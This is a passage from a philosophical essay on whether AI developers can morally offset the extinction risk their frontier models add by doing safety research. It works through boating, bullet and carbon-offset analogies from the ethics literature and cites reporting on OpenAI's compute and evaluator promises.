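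That is a large concession for anyone using Chappell's argument to defend developers. He had in mind cases like carbon offsetting, where each act does a small amount of harm spread over many people, which is very different from human extinction.

Two of his variations also make a developer harder to defend. In one, the woman would have dumped her barrel whether or not she could pay anyone off, and Chappell thinks she then shares the responsibility. A developer that would have entered the industry for the money, with or without a careless rival, resembles her. In the other, a philanthropist would have paid the neighbour if she hadn't, so the farm would have survived without her. Chappell is unsure about this case. The AI counterpart is a rival that a government was about to stop anyway.

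In one respect, though, a developer is better placed than the woman. Once her neighbour has taken the money, she can leave and the river will stay clean. But if a developer is holding off a rival by competing with it, the rival could return as soon as the developer leaves.

Suppose the river has only one mooring. Ned's boat would release 150 units, and the man can keep Ned off the water only by taking the mooring and making the trip himself, releasing 100. Everyone in town is safer if the man goes, but he still imposes one expected death compared with a day with no boats. Berkey reports that Barry and Cullity don't think an overall reduction in risk is enough to justify adding one risk while preventing another. That seems too strict here, because the people he endangers would all want him to go.

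But this is the lesser-evil defence again, not an offset. A developer that uses it also has to show that nothing safer, such as a binding law, could stop the rival.

There is also a good reason not to let people use this excuse freely. Suppose the two boats are equally dirty, and each man would take the mooring if the other didn't. Whichever man goes boating can say that the town would have been no safer if he had stayed home. On the Standard Baseline he imposes no risk, yet the town faces an extra expected death that the two men could have prevented by both staying home. Under the Attributional Baseline, neither man has this excuse. Several developers can each sincerely believe that the others are less careful, even though at most one of them can be right.

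Byrne objects that someone who forestalls other risks can still wrong the person she kills. In his example, Annie fires a bullet into the air and prevents someone else from firing one. Her bullet comes down and kills Ben. Byrne thinks Annie has wronged Ben, and would have done so even if she had stopped four other bullets. However, he says the same about a boater who extracts as much toxin as she released, if Ben drinks some of hers. The boater may have acted permissibly, as Barry and Cullity claim, and still have wronged Ben. If Byrne is right, even a developer that sequesters all the risk it adds could wrong the people its model kills.

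### Safer methods, laws and defences

Giving rivals safer methods also seems to be forestalling. A developer that publishes a technique for detecting deception in models helps other companies impose less risk, roughly as someone who donates cleaner stoves helps other cooks pollute less. On the Attributional Baseline, the developer can't count the danger it prevents this way against the danger it adds. The same goes for persuading a government to restrain other companies. Much of what developers cite as their contribution to safety would then do nothing to justify their capability work, however much good it does.

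This seems harsher than the verdict on the man who pays Ned. Ned intends to do something wrong, whereas a family cooking on a smoky stove may have no alternative. Some developers may likewise want to be careful but lack a good method. It is hard to see why helping them should count for as little as making a deal with someone reckless. But Barry and Cullity's Attributional Baseline leaves out any risk imposition that the agent prevents, whether or not it is wrongful.

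Defences against systems already released have a stronger claim to count, because they resemble sequestering. Barry and Cullity's theory allows full credit for them, provided the developer didn't release those systems itself and wasn't already obliged to do the work.

A defence against *future* systems is harder to classify. If the man fits water filters in the town's kitchens instead of running an extractor, the filters protect people from the toxin in the river now, which is close to sequestering. They will also protect people from whatever Ned releases next week. Ned will still go boating, but his trip will no longer endanger anyone, so one could say that the filters have prevented him from imposing a risk. Repairing a flaw in an operating system likewise protects people against both this year's models and next year's. If protection against future models counts as forestalling, a developer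 can claim only part of what its defensive work achieves.

### What a developer already owes

The Moralized Baseline raises the question of which safety work a developer owes independently. A useful test is whether the developer would still owe that work if it did no capability work.

Many legal duties fail that test. A law might require developers to assess a model before releasing it, but a company with no model has nothing to assess. Suppose the town passes a law that every motor boat must carry a working extractor. The man in *Boating and Extracting* owes the extraction only because he goes boating, so it can still count in his favour. If the duty counted as independent, he would lose credit for the extraction, and the new law would make his trip wrong even though he obeyed it, which can't be right. Most such duties concern a developer's own models anyway, and the first row of the ledger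 already includes their effect.

Promises are a more likely source of independent obligations. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Its Superalignment team was to do the work. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received close to that amount. The team drew instead on the company's ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

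One of these people said that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. The figure could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. According to reports summarised by Quartz, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

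Promising safety research doesn't always make that research independently owed. If the man tells the town in advance that he will extract as much toxin as he releases, he shouldn't lose credit for keeping his word. Otherwise, nobody could announce an offset without losing credit for it. In *Business Opportunity*, by contrast, he owes the extraction whether or not he goes boating, and the town has paid him for it. OpenAI's promise looks closer to that case, because it concerned computing power that the company already had, so the obligation didn't depend on training another model. If researchers joined OpenAI because of the promise, the company also got something in return.

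If so, OpenAI's alignment research only fulfils its promise until it has used the promised amount of compute, and only research beyond that could offset any risk. That amount is fixed, because OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, not compute it acquired later.

The Moralized Baseline also gives an odd result when someone breaks a promise. Suppose the 0.6 points of owed safety work in the ledger are promised research. If the developer does the research, it scores +0.5. If it doesn't, it leaves people 0.6 points worse off but still scores +0.5, because the baseline changes only when the agent does what it owes. To capture what is wrong with breaking the promise, one would have to compare the developer with a version of itself that kept its word and did nothing else. The developer that broke its promise would then score +1.1.

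In August 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that a new monitoring system adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers. The system is one of the measures in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which is about monitoring, aligning and containing the company's own models. Because the system is a safeguard, it reduces the risk OpenAI adds and doesn't fulfil the 2023 promise, which also used the figure of 20 per cent.

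Altman's pledge on outside evaluators is similar. He promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI with the same access as employees, and in November the company signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI may well be obliged to fulfil the rest of the promise, but the evaluators will examine OpenAI's own models, so even full access would be a precaution rather than an offset.

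A company can also take on obligations in exchange for official permission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, describes 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when they allowed OpenAI to restructure. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, when deciding on safety and security. OpenAI received something valuable in return, as the man does in *Business Opportunity*. But the duty governs how directors decide and doesn't set an amount of safety research, so it is difficult to count toward an offset.

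A mission statement alone is a weaker basis for an obligation because the company can rewrite it. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured.

A more far-reaching possibility is that people owe some risk reduction they never promised or sold. Hill, in *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting*, argues that if you can remove toxin from a river by flipping a switch, without burdening yourself or anyone else, you must flip it whether or not you go boating. If so, the man in *Boating and Extracting* was already obliged to extract, and he fails on the Moralized Baseline too. Hill supports the argument with a second example, a gun that can dissolve other people's bullets.

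On Hill's argument, a developer would get no credit for its cheapest safety work. If its researchers have already found a better way to monitor models, and publishing it would cost almost nothing and help nobody do harm, the company ought to publish it anyway. An expensive research programme is more plausibly optional. The developer could therefore get credit for expensive safety work but not for cheaper work that protected people more.

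### Berkey's alternative

Cost is also central to Berkey's own proposal. He accepts the Standard and Moralized Baselines but rejects the Attributional Baseline, and he rejects the Combined Baseline insofar as it withholds credit for forestalling. He agrees that something is wrong with the man paying Ned and taking his place. The man's boating is just as dangerous as Ned's, and he uses Ned's bad intentions to justify a trip that benefits only himself and that he could not otherwise justify.

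Berkey thinks this is clearest if no extractor exists. In that case, nobody may go boating, because no amount of fun justifies an expected death. If paying Ned made the trip permissible, it would be permissible only because Ned was willing to do wrong.

Suppose instead that the man could run an extractor for $100 or pay Ned $100 to stay at home. He could then permissibly go boating whatever Ned intended, so he gains nothing from Ned's bad intentions. Berkey accepts that it may still be wrong to pay Ned instead of running the extractor, but he thinks it is much less seriously wrong than paying Ned when no extractor exists. On Barry and Cullity's theory, paying Ned is equally wrong in both cases.

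If Ned would accept $50, Berkey finds the deal even more objectionable. The townspeople are no worse off than if Ned had held out for $100, but the man now saves $50 because his neighbour is willing to poison them. Berkey proposes that one person's wrongful intentions shouldn't make it easier or cheaper for someone else to impose risks permissibly.

His main objection to Barry and Cullity uses a case that combines these prices. The river already contains 1,000 units of toxin, enough to cause ten expected deaths. Ned and the man are each about to add another 100 units. The man can extract toxin for $1 a unit or pay Ned $50 not to add his.

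| What the man does before boating | Cost | Toxin in the river afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts 100 units | $100 | 1,100 units | 11 |
| Pays Ned | $50 | 1,100 units | 11 |
| Pays Ned and extracts 50 units | $100 | 1,050 units | 10.5 |

The townspeople have every reason to want him to pay Ned and also extract 50 units, but Barry and Cullity's theory forbids this. If he does both, the Attributional Baseline is a river with 1,000 units in it, and he adds 50, or half an expected death. If he only extracts, Ned goes boating anyway, so the baseline is 1,100 units. The man then adds nothing and is allowed to go boating.

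Berkey concludes that we should reject any theory that permits only extraction and forbids doing something better for the town at the same price. Barry and Cullity suggest at one point that forestalling might be justified when it is necessary to reduce the overall risk, but Berkey argues that their definition of the baseline and their comments on a later case rule this out.

A defender of the theory might answer that the act with the best results isn't always permissible, since most people wouldn't let a surgeon kill one patient to save five. But the surgeon's victim has a complaint that saving the other five doesn't answer. On the river, each person in town is safer if the man combines the two methods than if he only extracts, so it is unclear who could object to his combining them.

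Berkey proposes instead that someone who imposes a risk must spend at least what it would cost to remove all of it by sequestering, and must spend that money on whatever mix of sequestering and forestalling lowers the total risk most. The man must therefore spend $100, and he lowers the total risk most by paying Ned and extracting 50 units.

This rule is more generous to developers than Barry and Cullity's because research that makes rivals safer can count, as can work on laws that restrain them. It is also more demanding, because a developer can't spend less just because its rivals are reckless. Suppose that removing the 2.0 points added by its capability work would cost $20 billion if it used only defences against existing systems. It would have to spend $20 billion on safety, even if it could offset the same 2.0 points by stopping a dangerous rival for $1 billion.

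The minimum might be even higher. Berkey points out that carbon offsets are cheap partly because few people buy them, which leaves the easiest reductions available. He thinks people who emit for luxury should pay what offsets would cost if everyone who ought to buy them did. Similarly, if other developers have neglected their share of safety work and left easy projects undone, a conscientious developer should budget as though the others had already done those projects.

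### If no sum could remove the risk

Berkey's minimum depends on sequestering having a price, but a frontier model may add a risk that no amount of money can remove in this way.

One reason is that sequestering only works if there is enough existing danger to remove. The river in Berkey's example holds 1,000 units, so a boater can always find another 100 to extract. There is likewise far more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere than any one traveller emits. But if the systems already released account for only 0.8 points of catastrophe risk, even perfect defences against them can't offset a new model that adds 2.0. This shortfall is likely whenever each generation of models is much more dangerous than the last. Defences against the new model itself don't make up the difference, because those count as safeguards, and the 2.0 points are the risk that remains after safeguards.

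The developer is then like the man on a river where extractors don't exist. It can't meet Berkey's minimum, however much it spends, and pointing to a careless rival doesn't help. Despite their dispute about forestalling, Berkey agrees with Barry and Cullity that if the risk is too serious for the developer's purposes to justify, no amount of safety spending makes it permissible.

The condition about purposes matters because Berkey's boater wants only an afternoon's fun, while a developer may hope to cure diseases. The developer could argue that benefits that large justify some risk.

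Berkey also accepts that other people's wrongful plans can sometimes make it permissible for us to do what would otherwise be wrong. If someone is about to commit murder, a third party may use necessary and proportionate force to stop him. The intended victim's interest justifies this force, not any benefit to the defender. A developer that says it builds dangerous models only to keep worse ones from being built appeals to the same kind of reason. It could make this claim more believable by committing to stop if its rivals did.

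## The view that grave harms cannot be offset

Under Berkey's rule, a developer can make up for a serious risk if all of it can be removed and the developer spends enough. Other philosophers think some acts are so wrong that no good done elsewhere could make them permissible. In John and colleagues' example, Marvin burns down a house with a family of six inside because he enjoys it. He knows this is wrong, so he gives a large sum to an organisation that makes new buildings in low-income countries safer from fire. His donation prevents at least as many deaths as he caused.

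They compare Marvin with Nikita, who flies from London to Thailand for a holiday and pays for trees that will absorb at least as much carbon as she emits. They estimate that her flight causes 0.0009 expected deaths, or about two weeks of lost life. Many people think the trees make her flight permissible, but almost nobody thinks the donation makes it permissible for Marvin to burn the house. Yet both do some harm and then prevent at least as much harm of a similar kind, hoping to make the first act permissible.

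Broome once argued that offsets like Nikita's stop the emissions from hurting anyone, but he later pointed out that the weather is chaotic. John and colleagues use this to argue that Nikita still harms some people and spares others, as Marvin does. If so, the most obvious remaining difference is that Marvin's act is much worse. Someone who thinks that only grave harms cannot be offset would say that this is why Nikita's offsetting succeeds and Marvin's fails. John and colleagues disagree, and conclude that Nikita acts wrongly too.

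### The impossibility result

Their argument is that the following five principles can't all be true:

1. *Minimal Offsetting.* At least one wrong act becomes permissible if the agent follows it with an offset that spares other people a similar harm.
2. *No Extreme Offsets.* At least one wrong act is beyond any offset.
3. *Non-Arbitrariness.* If an offset can make one wrong act permissible, then some offset, perhaps a larger one, can do the same for an act that is only negligibly worse.
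4. *Transitivity.* If one wrong act is no less serious than a second, and the second is no less serious than a third, then the first is no less serious than the third.
5. *Deontic Density.* If one act is noticeably worse than another, some possible act falls between them in seriousness.

Suppose an offset can make a hard shove permissible. Deontic Density lets us construct a series of acts from the shove to a massacre, each negligibly worse than the one before. Transitivity ensures that each act is more serious than every earlier one. Non-Arbitrariness implies that if some offset works for one act in the series, some offset works for the next, so some offset works for the massacre. The series can end with an act as terrible as we like, so any act can be offset, which contradicts No Extreme Offsets.

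(Strictly, the proof needs small steps all the way up, which is slightly more than Deontic Density guarantees as worded. John and colleagues explain that they mean there are no large gaps.)

Anyone who keeps Transitivity and Deontic Density and still believes in this kind of offset must therefore accept either that every wrong, including Marvin's, could be offset in this way, or that the series contains two almost equally serious wrongs, only one of which could be offset.

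### Which principle to give up

John and colleagues give up Minimal Offsetting. They point out that we rarely believe in offsets outside environmental cases. Punching a colleague in the face seems wrong even if you then give a large sum to an anti-bullying charity. They suspect that we are biased about carbon because many of the victims are anonymous, poor or not yet born. We may also be confusing two judgements. Someone who has flown may well have a duty to donate, but it doesn't follow that flying was permissible. They accept that, on their view, everybody who has ever relied on a carbon offset to justify an avoidable flight acted wrongly.

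A defender of offsetting has to reject something else. Rejecting No Extreme Offsets is a poor choice, because a large enough donation could then make genocide permissible. Rejecting Transitivity isn't much better. Some philosophers have questioned whether "better than" is transitive for outcomes, but John and colleagues see no similar reason to doubt that "more serious than" is transitive for wrongs.

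Rejecting Deontic Density means believing that wrongs fall into groups separated by wide gaps in seriousness. For example, every intentional killing might be far worse than any other wrong, and only the lesser wrongs could be offset. John and colleagues object that the groups would overlap. An attacker who barely intended to injure his victim may have done something less serious than an extremely reckless driver.

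Their stronger objection uses a series of acts that begins with a paper cut and ends with murder, each slightly more likely to kill the victim than the one before. If there were a gap, a tiny increase in that chance would at some point make the act dramatically worse. One could avoid this by holding that any chance of murder, however small, is as bad as murder, but that would rule out far too much.

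This objection matters for developers because the acts in the series impose risks, as theirs do. A developer can't claim to be in a lower clump because it only *might* kill people, and its critics can't put every act with any chance of causing extinction in a separate class.

That leaves Non-Arbitrariness. John and colleagues imagine that a $10,000 donation to a workplace safety group makes up for breaking a colleague's arm, but that donating millions wouldn't make up for a very slightly worse break. They think this is absurd without a principled reason for drawing the line there, and they doubt anyone can find one.

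Non-Arbitrariness is still the principle a defender should give up. The broken arm case seems absurd because an agent on one side of the line has done nothing wrong and an agent on the other has done something seriously wrong. But offsets may also be partial, as Foerster allows. Suppose, on an invented scale, that offsets can never remove more than 10 points of wrongness. An act of 10 points can then become permissible. An act of 11 points is still wrong, but offsets can reduce it to one point, so crossing the line makes little difference. If Marvin's fire is worth 1,000 points, at least 990 remain however much he donates.

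John and colleagues themselves accept a similar threshold. They think any wrongful act could become permissible if it were necessary to save enough people from a terrible fate. If the threshold were a thousand people, an act that saved 999 would still be slightly wrong.

The defender still has to explain why offsets have a limit. One possible reason is that people can reasonably put up with small harms for the sake of others, but nobody has to accept being killed to make strangers safer. If so, safety work could make up for a developer's minor risks but would do little to excuse a serious risk of catastrophe.

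Alternatively, something other than the seriousness of a harm may decide whether it can be offset. Elson (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, defends carbon offsets but agrees that if Teresa pulls his cat's tail, she can't make up for it by paying a friend not to pull the tail of the friend's own cat. The wrong isn't grave, but Elson thinks the offset fails because the cat is an identifiable victim whom Teresa could have left alone or compensated, and because she disturbs a morally privileged distribution of harms. He thinks neither is true of carbon emissions.

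Deigan (2021), in *Offsetting Harm*, defends offsetting a harm by helping the person harmed. In his example, a villain's machine is about to give someone a zap that hurts more the more weight is on the machine's scale. A passer-by can remove a weight only by adding another or paying a large fee. He has a red one-pound weight but would prefer a blue one, so he swaps it for a blue one-pound weight from the scale. Deigan thinks the swap is permissible, even though the red weight adds to the pain. He proposes that the rule against doing harm should forbid only increases in harm that the agent doesn't offset.

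The impossibility result doesn't affect this defence, because Minimal Offsetting is about benefits to *other* people. Someone could reject Minimal Offsetting, keep the other four principles and still allow the passer-by to swap the weights.

### From a steak dinner to ruined cities

In *Can we offset immorality?*, Askell, one of John's co-authors, had already worried about what offsetting might justify. She imagines that eating a steak causes 10 units of expected harm to future cows, and that a $50 donation to an animal charity produces 50 units of wellbeing. Eating the steak and donating leaves the world better off than doing neither. If that is what makes it permissible, it shouldn't matter who benefits, so donating $30 to a charity for people would also be enough if it produced 50 units. The seriousness of the wrong shouldn't matter either, so a large enough donation could justify theft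 or torture.

*The Offsetting Puzzle*, an essay from the blog Fake Nous, sets out the reasoning in four steps:

1. Doing neither the bad act nor the offset is permissible.
2. Doing both is better than doing neither.
3. If one option is permissible and another is better, the other is permissible too.
4. Therefore, doing both is permissible.

These steps don't limit how bad the first act can be, so they apply to killing a neighbour as well as to taking a flight. Most non-consequentialists would reject the third step, since it can be wrong to kill one person even if this saves five.

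One objection is that the diner could skip the steak and donate anyway. Askell replies that this standard also condemns vegetarians who give nothing to charity. She also thinks we should judge a choice by what the person would actually do next. If the diner would never donate without eating the steak, skipping the steak and donating isn't a relevant alternative.

John and colleagues answer that most people who buy offsets could easily donate without doing the harm. They make an exception for someone who can afford to donate only because of the harmful act, such as a traveller who earns the money on a business trip. A developer that pays for safety research by selling its models is in much the same position. But John and colleagues think this is a choice of the lesser evil, and doubt that it is really offsetting.

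Askell suggests three arguments that someone who judges acts by their harm could use to avoid approving of torture. First, the worse an act is, the less likely that doing it and offsetting it is the best available option. Second, a society in which people did terrible things and then offset them would be awful to live in. Third, people who got used to offsetting would probably do less good over their lives than people who tried to behave as well as they could. She concludes that in practice we can offset at most trivial wrongs. But all three arguments depend on facts that could have been different, and she thinks this should worry anyone who judges acts by their harm.

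In Slate Star Codex's *Ethics Offsets*, Scott Alexander struggles to explain why a rich man may not commit a murder and then save ten lives. His best answer is that the murderer crosses a "Schelling fence", a line that people find easy to agree on and defend, and that less scrupulous people might follow him across it. He then wonders whether the murderer could also offset the harm of leading others across that line.

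Alexander replied to Askell in Slate Star Codex's *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017). He extends her worry to a billionaire who destroys cities for fun and builds better ones elsewhere. In his terms, axiology concerns which states of the world are better, morality is the set of workable rules that lets people in a community trust one another, and law is what the state enforces. He argues that "you can offset axiology, but not morality". Emitting carbon makes the world worse but breaks no moral rule, so cleaning up the carbon is enough. Murder does break a moral rule, and saving another life doesn't make up for that. Normally, he thinks, law takes priority over morality, and morality over axiology.

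Alexander compares two acts to show that a harm's seriousness doesn't determine whether it can be offset. One person builds a power plant that emits a million tons of carbon a year and prevents 1.1 million tons of emissions elsewhere. Another spits in a stranger's face and donates to a fund that prevents spitting. Alexander is comfortable with the plant but not with the spitting.

At the mortality rate used for Nikita's flight, the million tonnes of carbon dioxide in the first case would cause about 226 deaths, almost 40 times as many as Marvin's fire. If the plant really is acceptable, a harm can't be impossible to offset just because it is serious. John and colleagues could reply that we find the plant acceptable only because we can't picture the 226 people.

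Alexander doesn't treat moral rules as absolute. He would accept a murder that cured all cancer forever, and he admits that his theory is rather hand-wavy. Its main weakness is that it depends on which rules a community happens to have, as he notes in the case of meat. If campaigners are trying to make eating meat as shocking as murder, a person who eats a cheeseburger and donates still undermines their rule.

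Capability work raises the same difficulty. No settled rule forbids companies from building powerful AI, though many people want one. But there is a settled rule against gambling with strangers' lives, and if a developer's models might kill everyone, building them seems to break it. A community's rules may also lag behind a new danger. The first people to handle a deadly new substance would break no established rule about it, but that wouldn't show they could offset the deaths it caused.

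### Doing only the good act

Hill argues that we can't offset grave harms even when the protective act works perfectly. In a paper forthcoming in *Ethics, Policy, and Environment*, he imagines a gun with a switch that dissolves bullets other people have fired, each of which would have killed someone. You stand near a crowd and fire recklessly because you want to see how the gun works. You know some people will die, but you leave the switch on just long enough to save one person for each one you kill. Hill concludes that you "should have just flipped the switch without going around shooting recklessly."

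He thinks this is a counterexample to Barry and Cullity's theory. The man who goes boating and runs an extractor also leaves the expected number of deaths unchanged and removes a danger that other people have already released. If the theory permits the boat trip, it seems to permit the shooting.

Several referees tried to defend the theory. One argued that you owe the crowd such an easy rescue anyway, so it earns you no credit under the Moralized Baseline. Hill replies that the extractor also works at the flip of a switch. So the theory must either condemn the boater it was supposed to excuse or excuse the shooter as well.

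Barry and Cullity might avoid this problem by supposing that the extractor is expensive to run. The boater would then have no duty to run it and would get credit for doing so. But we can also suppose that dissolving each bullet costs $10,000. You have no duty to spend that much on every stranger, so on their theory the lives you save count in your favour. Firing into the crowd still seems terribly wrong, so their theory needs some other way to distinguish the shooter from the boater.

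Two referees suggested that the difference is whether we can trace each death to the person who caused it. Everyone's toxin mixes in the river, so nobody can say whose toxin killed whom, whereas each bullet kills a particular person. Hill replies by imagining bullets that mingle in the air and separate again before they land. Shooting these at a crowd seems no better than shooting ordinary bullets. Similarly, a developer whose model helped cause a catastrophe would be no easier to justify if nobody could trace the model's part in it.

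Another referee suggested that the shooter might act wrongly because he leaves people in danger that he could remove, not because he imposes any risk. Hill answers that one could say the same about the cases Barry and Cullity use to support their theory. The suggestion is also an odd explanation of why it is wrong to shoot at a crowd.

Hill offers a simpler case with three buttons. Button A gives you the pleasure of a martini. Button B gives you the same pleasure but adds one expected cancer death in a neighbouring community. Button C removes one expected cancer death there. You can press C with either of the others, but you can't press both A and B. Pressing B and C leaves the neighbours no worse off than pressing nothing. Hill thinks pressing B and C is still wrong, because pressing A and C would have given you the same pleasure and left the neighbours safer.

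In *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, Stefánsson objects that the money people spend on offsets would do far more good if they gave it to a malaria charity. Hill objects instead that even an offset that undid all of the expected harm wouldn't entitle you to cause it.

The buttons are a useful test for developers, but the answer depends on what each button does. If a company could get nearly the same benefits from safer, less capable systems, it has a button like A and should press it. If only a frontier model could cure certain diseases, then B offers a benefit that A doesn't, and a more serious one than a martini. Some safety research may also be possible only on frontier models, in which case part of C doesn't work unless somebody presses B. Deigan's passer-by faces a similar restriction, because he would have to pay a large fee to remove a weight without adding one.

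### Is a small chance of extinction more like a flight or a fire?

Like Nikita, a developer doesn't want to hurt anyone, can't say who would die, and makes something people find useful. Marvin knows six people are in the house, whereas most developers presumably think their next model will probably kill nobody.

In expected deaths, however, the developer is far closer to Marvin than to Nikita. With eight billion people alive, a model that added less than one in a billion to the chance of extinction would cause as many expected deaths as Marvin's fire. To cause as few as Nikita's flight, it could add only about one in nine trillion.

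Expected deaths may not be the right measure. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone has the same expected number of deaths as the certainty of killing 8,000 people chosen at random from the whole world, and both give each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying. Many people would call the first reckless and the second mass murder. One reason is that the gamble will almost certainly kill nobody, and John and colleagues agree that a chance of murder is less serious than a certain one. But to think the gamble no worse than Marvin's fire, we would have to count its 8,000 expected deaths as six or fewer.

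The gamble may also be worse than killing 8,000 people. After such a killing, billions of survivors could mourn the dead, punish the killer and prevent another. Extinction would leave nobody to do this, and it would also prevent every later generation from existing.

An example from John and colleagues suggests that if even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is this serious, nothing can offset it. A repressive government has hired Carolina, a mercenary, to kill civilians. She fires almost straight up, so that her bullets will come down on a crowd about 30 seconds later. Then she regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. Someone will put it on, but she doesn't know who. Suppose this lowers each person's chance of death by as much as her shots raised it. She has still clearly done wrong, even though no one's chance of death is higher than before she fired.

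But Carolina shot to kill, and she had no good reason to shoot. Imagine instead an engineer who blasts a route for a road that a mountain village needs. The blast adds a one-in-10,000 chance of an avalanche that would kill everyone in the village. She also shores up a different slope, which lowers the chance of such an avalanche by the same amount. This seems permissible if there is no safer route. A harm can therefore be as bad as possible for the people it threatens without ruling out an offset.

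Now suppose that the blast adds a one-in-50 chance and the work on the other slope removes a one-in-50 chance. The villagers are still no worse off than if she had stayed away, but they would surely ask her to shore up that slope without building the road. They had the same complaint when the risk was smaller, but now it is 200 times stronger because the blast takes away 200 times as much safety. This seems to explain how severity limits offsetting better than a threshold beyond which offsets stop working. The graver the risk an agent adds, the harder it is to justify adding it when the agent could have done only the protective work.

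The developer in the invented ledger also adds a one-in-50 risk, so people could make the same complaint against it, unless most of its safety work would be impossible without its capability work.

### The small risks of ordinary life

Developers can also point out that everyone endangers other people. We drive, light fires and pass on infections, and a morality that forbade every risk of death would forbid almost everything. Hill judges ordinary risks by how small they are and how much we would have to sacrifice to avoid them. He would have to give up driving, change his diet and turn down jobs that require flying to avoid his lifetime emissions, which shorten other people's lives by about six months in total. The boater, by contrast, could find another river, and 300 trips without an extractor would cause 300 expected deaths in one community.

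This defence justifies imposing risks without offsetting them. Hill says his emissions are permissible because they do little harm and would be hard to avoid, not because he offsets them. Drivers also don't offset the risk they impose by paying to save pedestrians in other towns. If a developer's risk were small enough for this defence, the developer wouldn't need to offset it.

The figures in the ledger are much too large for it. If people have an average of 40 years left to live, a 0.1-percentage-point rise in the chance of extinction shortens each person's expected life by about two weeks. Nikita's flight causes a loss of about two weeks in total, shared among everyone. A rise of half a point would shorten each person's expected life by more than ten weeks, compared with a total of 80 hours for all the young pedestrians endangered by Barry and Cullity's driver.

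A one-in-a-million risk is a harder case. It would reduce each person's life expectancy by only about 20 minutes, though it would also mean 8,000 expected deaths. Traffic kills far more people than that every year, and we don't ban cars. If a developer could show that its risk was this low and that its products were very useful, the comparison with driving would be a serious argument. It would then matter who had accepted the risk.

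Nobody asks pedestrians to consent to traffic, so consent can't be a strict requirement for every risk. But most people who are in danger from cars also travel in them or depend on deliveries. They can vote for lower speed limits or avoid a busy road, and after a fatal crash people can still investigate it and change the rules. By contrast, a handful of companies impose the risk from frontier models on everyone, including people who never use AI and people in countries with no power over those companies. Nobody can escape human extinction. Customers who pay for a model may accept its risks for themselves but not for anyone else, and a government that approves a model can speak for its own citizens at most.

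Deigan thinks consent doesn't matter once an offset is complete. The passer-by may swap the red weight for the blue one even if the victim objects, because the zap will hurt just as much either way. But everyone in that example can read the number on the scale, whereas people who object to a developer's plans may doubt that its safety work removes as much risk as the developer claims. If they are right, they will bear a risk that the developer has not offset.

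## Whether the people protected are the people endangered

Even if a developer removes as much risk as it adds, someone could still complain that it endangered her and protected somebody else. Stefánsson makes this complaint against carbon offsets, arguing that we owe the duty not to harm people to each person separately, so we can't fulfil it by harming one person and sparing another. If you break Abel's window, for example, fixing Beatrice's bike doesn't compensate him.

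### How an offset changes who suffers

A traveller who offsets a flight adds carbon to the air at one time and place and removes it at another, so the air never returns to exactly the state it would have been in. Because the weather is chaotic, tiny differences grow until they affect where and when storms form. Stefánsson concludes that emitting and offsetting changes the pattern of storms, floods and droughts over the following century, even if the total harm stays the same. Some people will suffer who would otherwise have been safe. According to John and colleagues, standard carbon offsets don't even benefit the same group that the emissions harm.

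Elson illustrates the problem with three people. If you stay at home, a tornado hits Sumaiya in 2057. If you fly and don't offset, one tornado hits Jessica in 2027 and another hits Alex in 2087. If you fly and offset, a tornado hits only Jessica. Flying and offsetting leads to one tornado, as staying at home does, but it hits Jessica instead of Sumaiya, and nobody will ever be able to tell Jessica why.

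Offsetting emissions in advance doesn't ensure that the people protected are the people endangered. Stefánsson imagines a baby who immediately offsets all its future emissions. Twenty years later, that person's Sunday drive might still cause a storm that hurts someone the offset never protected.

He allows one exception. Suppose you and your neighbour are both about to drive the same circuit, at the same speed, in similar cars. If you pay him to stay at home, you may prevent the very harm your own drive would cause. A developer that stopped a rival from releasing a nearly identical model might likewise protect exactly the people it endangered, but this is forestalling, which earns no credit on Barry and Cullity's theory.

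### Moving harm around without raising anyone's risk

Barry and Cullity accept that emitting and offsetting can change who suffers, but deny that it makes anyone's prospects worse. They compare it to shaking the bag in their lottery. If there are 100 people in the lottery, the shake has a 99 per cent chance of moving the harm to someone else, yet each person's chance of harm is still one in 100. We constantly do similar things. Pressing the button at a pedestrian crossing changes the timing of many drivers' journeys, and so probably changes who has an accident later. Barry and Cullity leave open whether moving harm around is in any way objectionable, but they think raising someone's risk is a different and more serious matter.

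Under their theory, it is still wrong for a boater called Greg to release toxin into one river and run his extractor in another. The total amount of toxin stays the same, but one town is in more danger and the other in less. We can say in advance which town will be worse off, and Greg can't easily justify endangering it by pointing to the other town's gain. When a traveller offsets emissions, we can't say in advance who will be worse off, provided the offsets work soon enough.

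Stefánsson and Willners reply with a different lottery, which Elson describes. Two bags contain identical sets of balls, most of which stand for people. Whoever you draw from one bag suffers a harm, and whoever you draw from the other receives a benefit. If you draw from both, the expected total harm doesn't change, but you will almost certainly hurt one person and help another. Stefánsson and Willners think you have strong moral reason not to. Barry and Cullity (2025), in *Another Shake of the Bag*, answer that this misses the point of their example. They argue that an act can change who suffers without worsening anyone's prospects, so evidence that offsetting changes who suffers isn't evidence that it worsens anyone's prospects.

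Elson would draw from both bags if he had a good reason to. He thinks everyone could reasonably accept the draw, because it raises nobody's risk. Jessica could reasonably refuse if she knew that she would be the victim, but nobody can know that.

Elson also denies that anyone is entitled to the existing distribution of harm. Suppose his students are playing musical chairs when he learns that one of the air-conditioning units above them will explode, but not which one. He can stop the music now or let it play for another 30 seconds. His choice affects who gets hurt, but neither option is the natural one, and the victim couldn't accuse him of injustice. He thinks the climate is like this, because everything we do already affects the weather.

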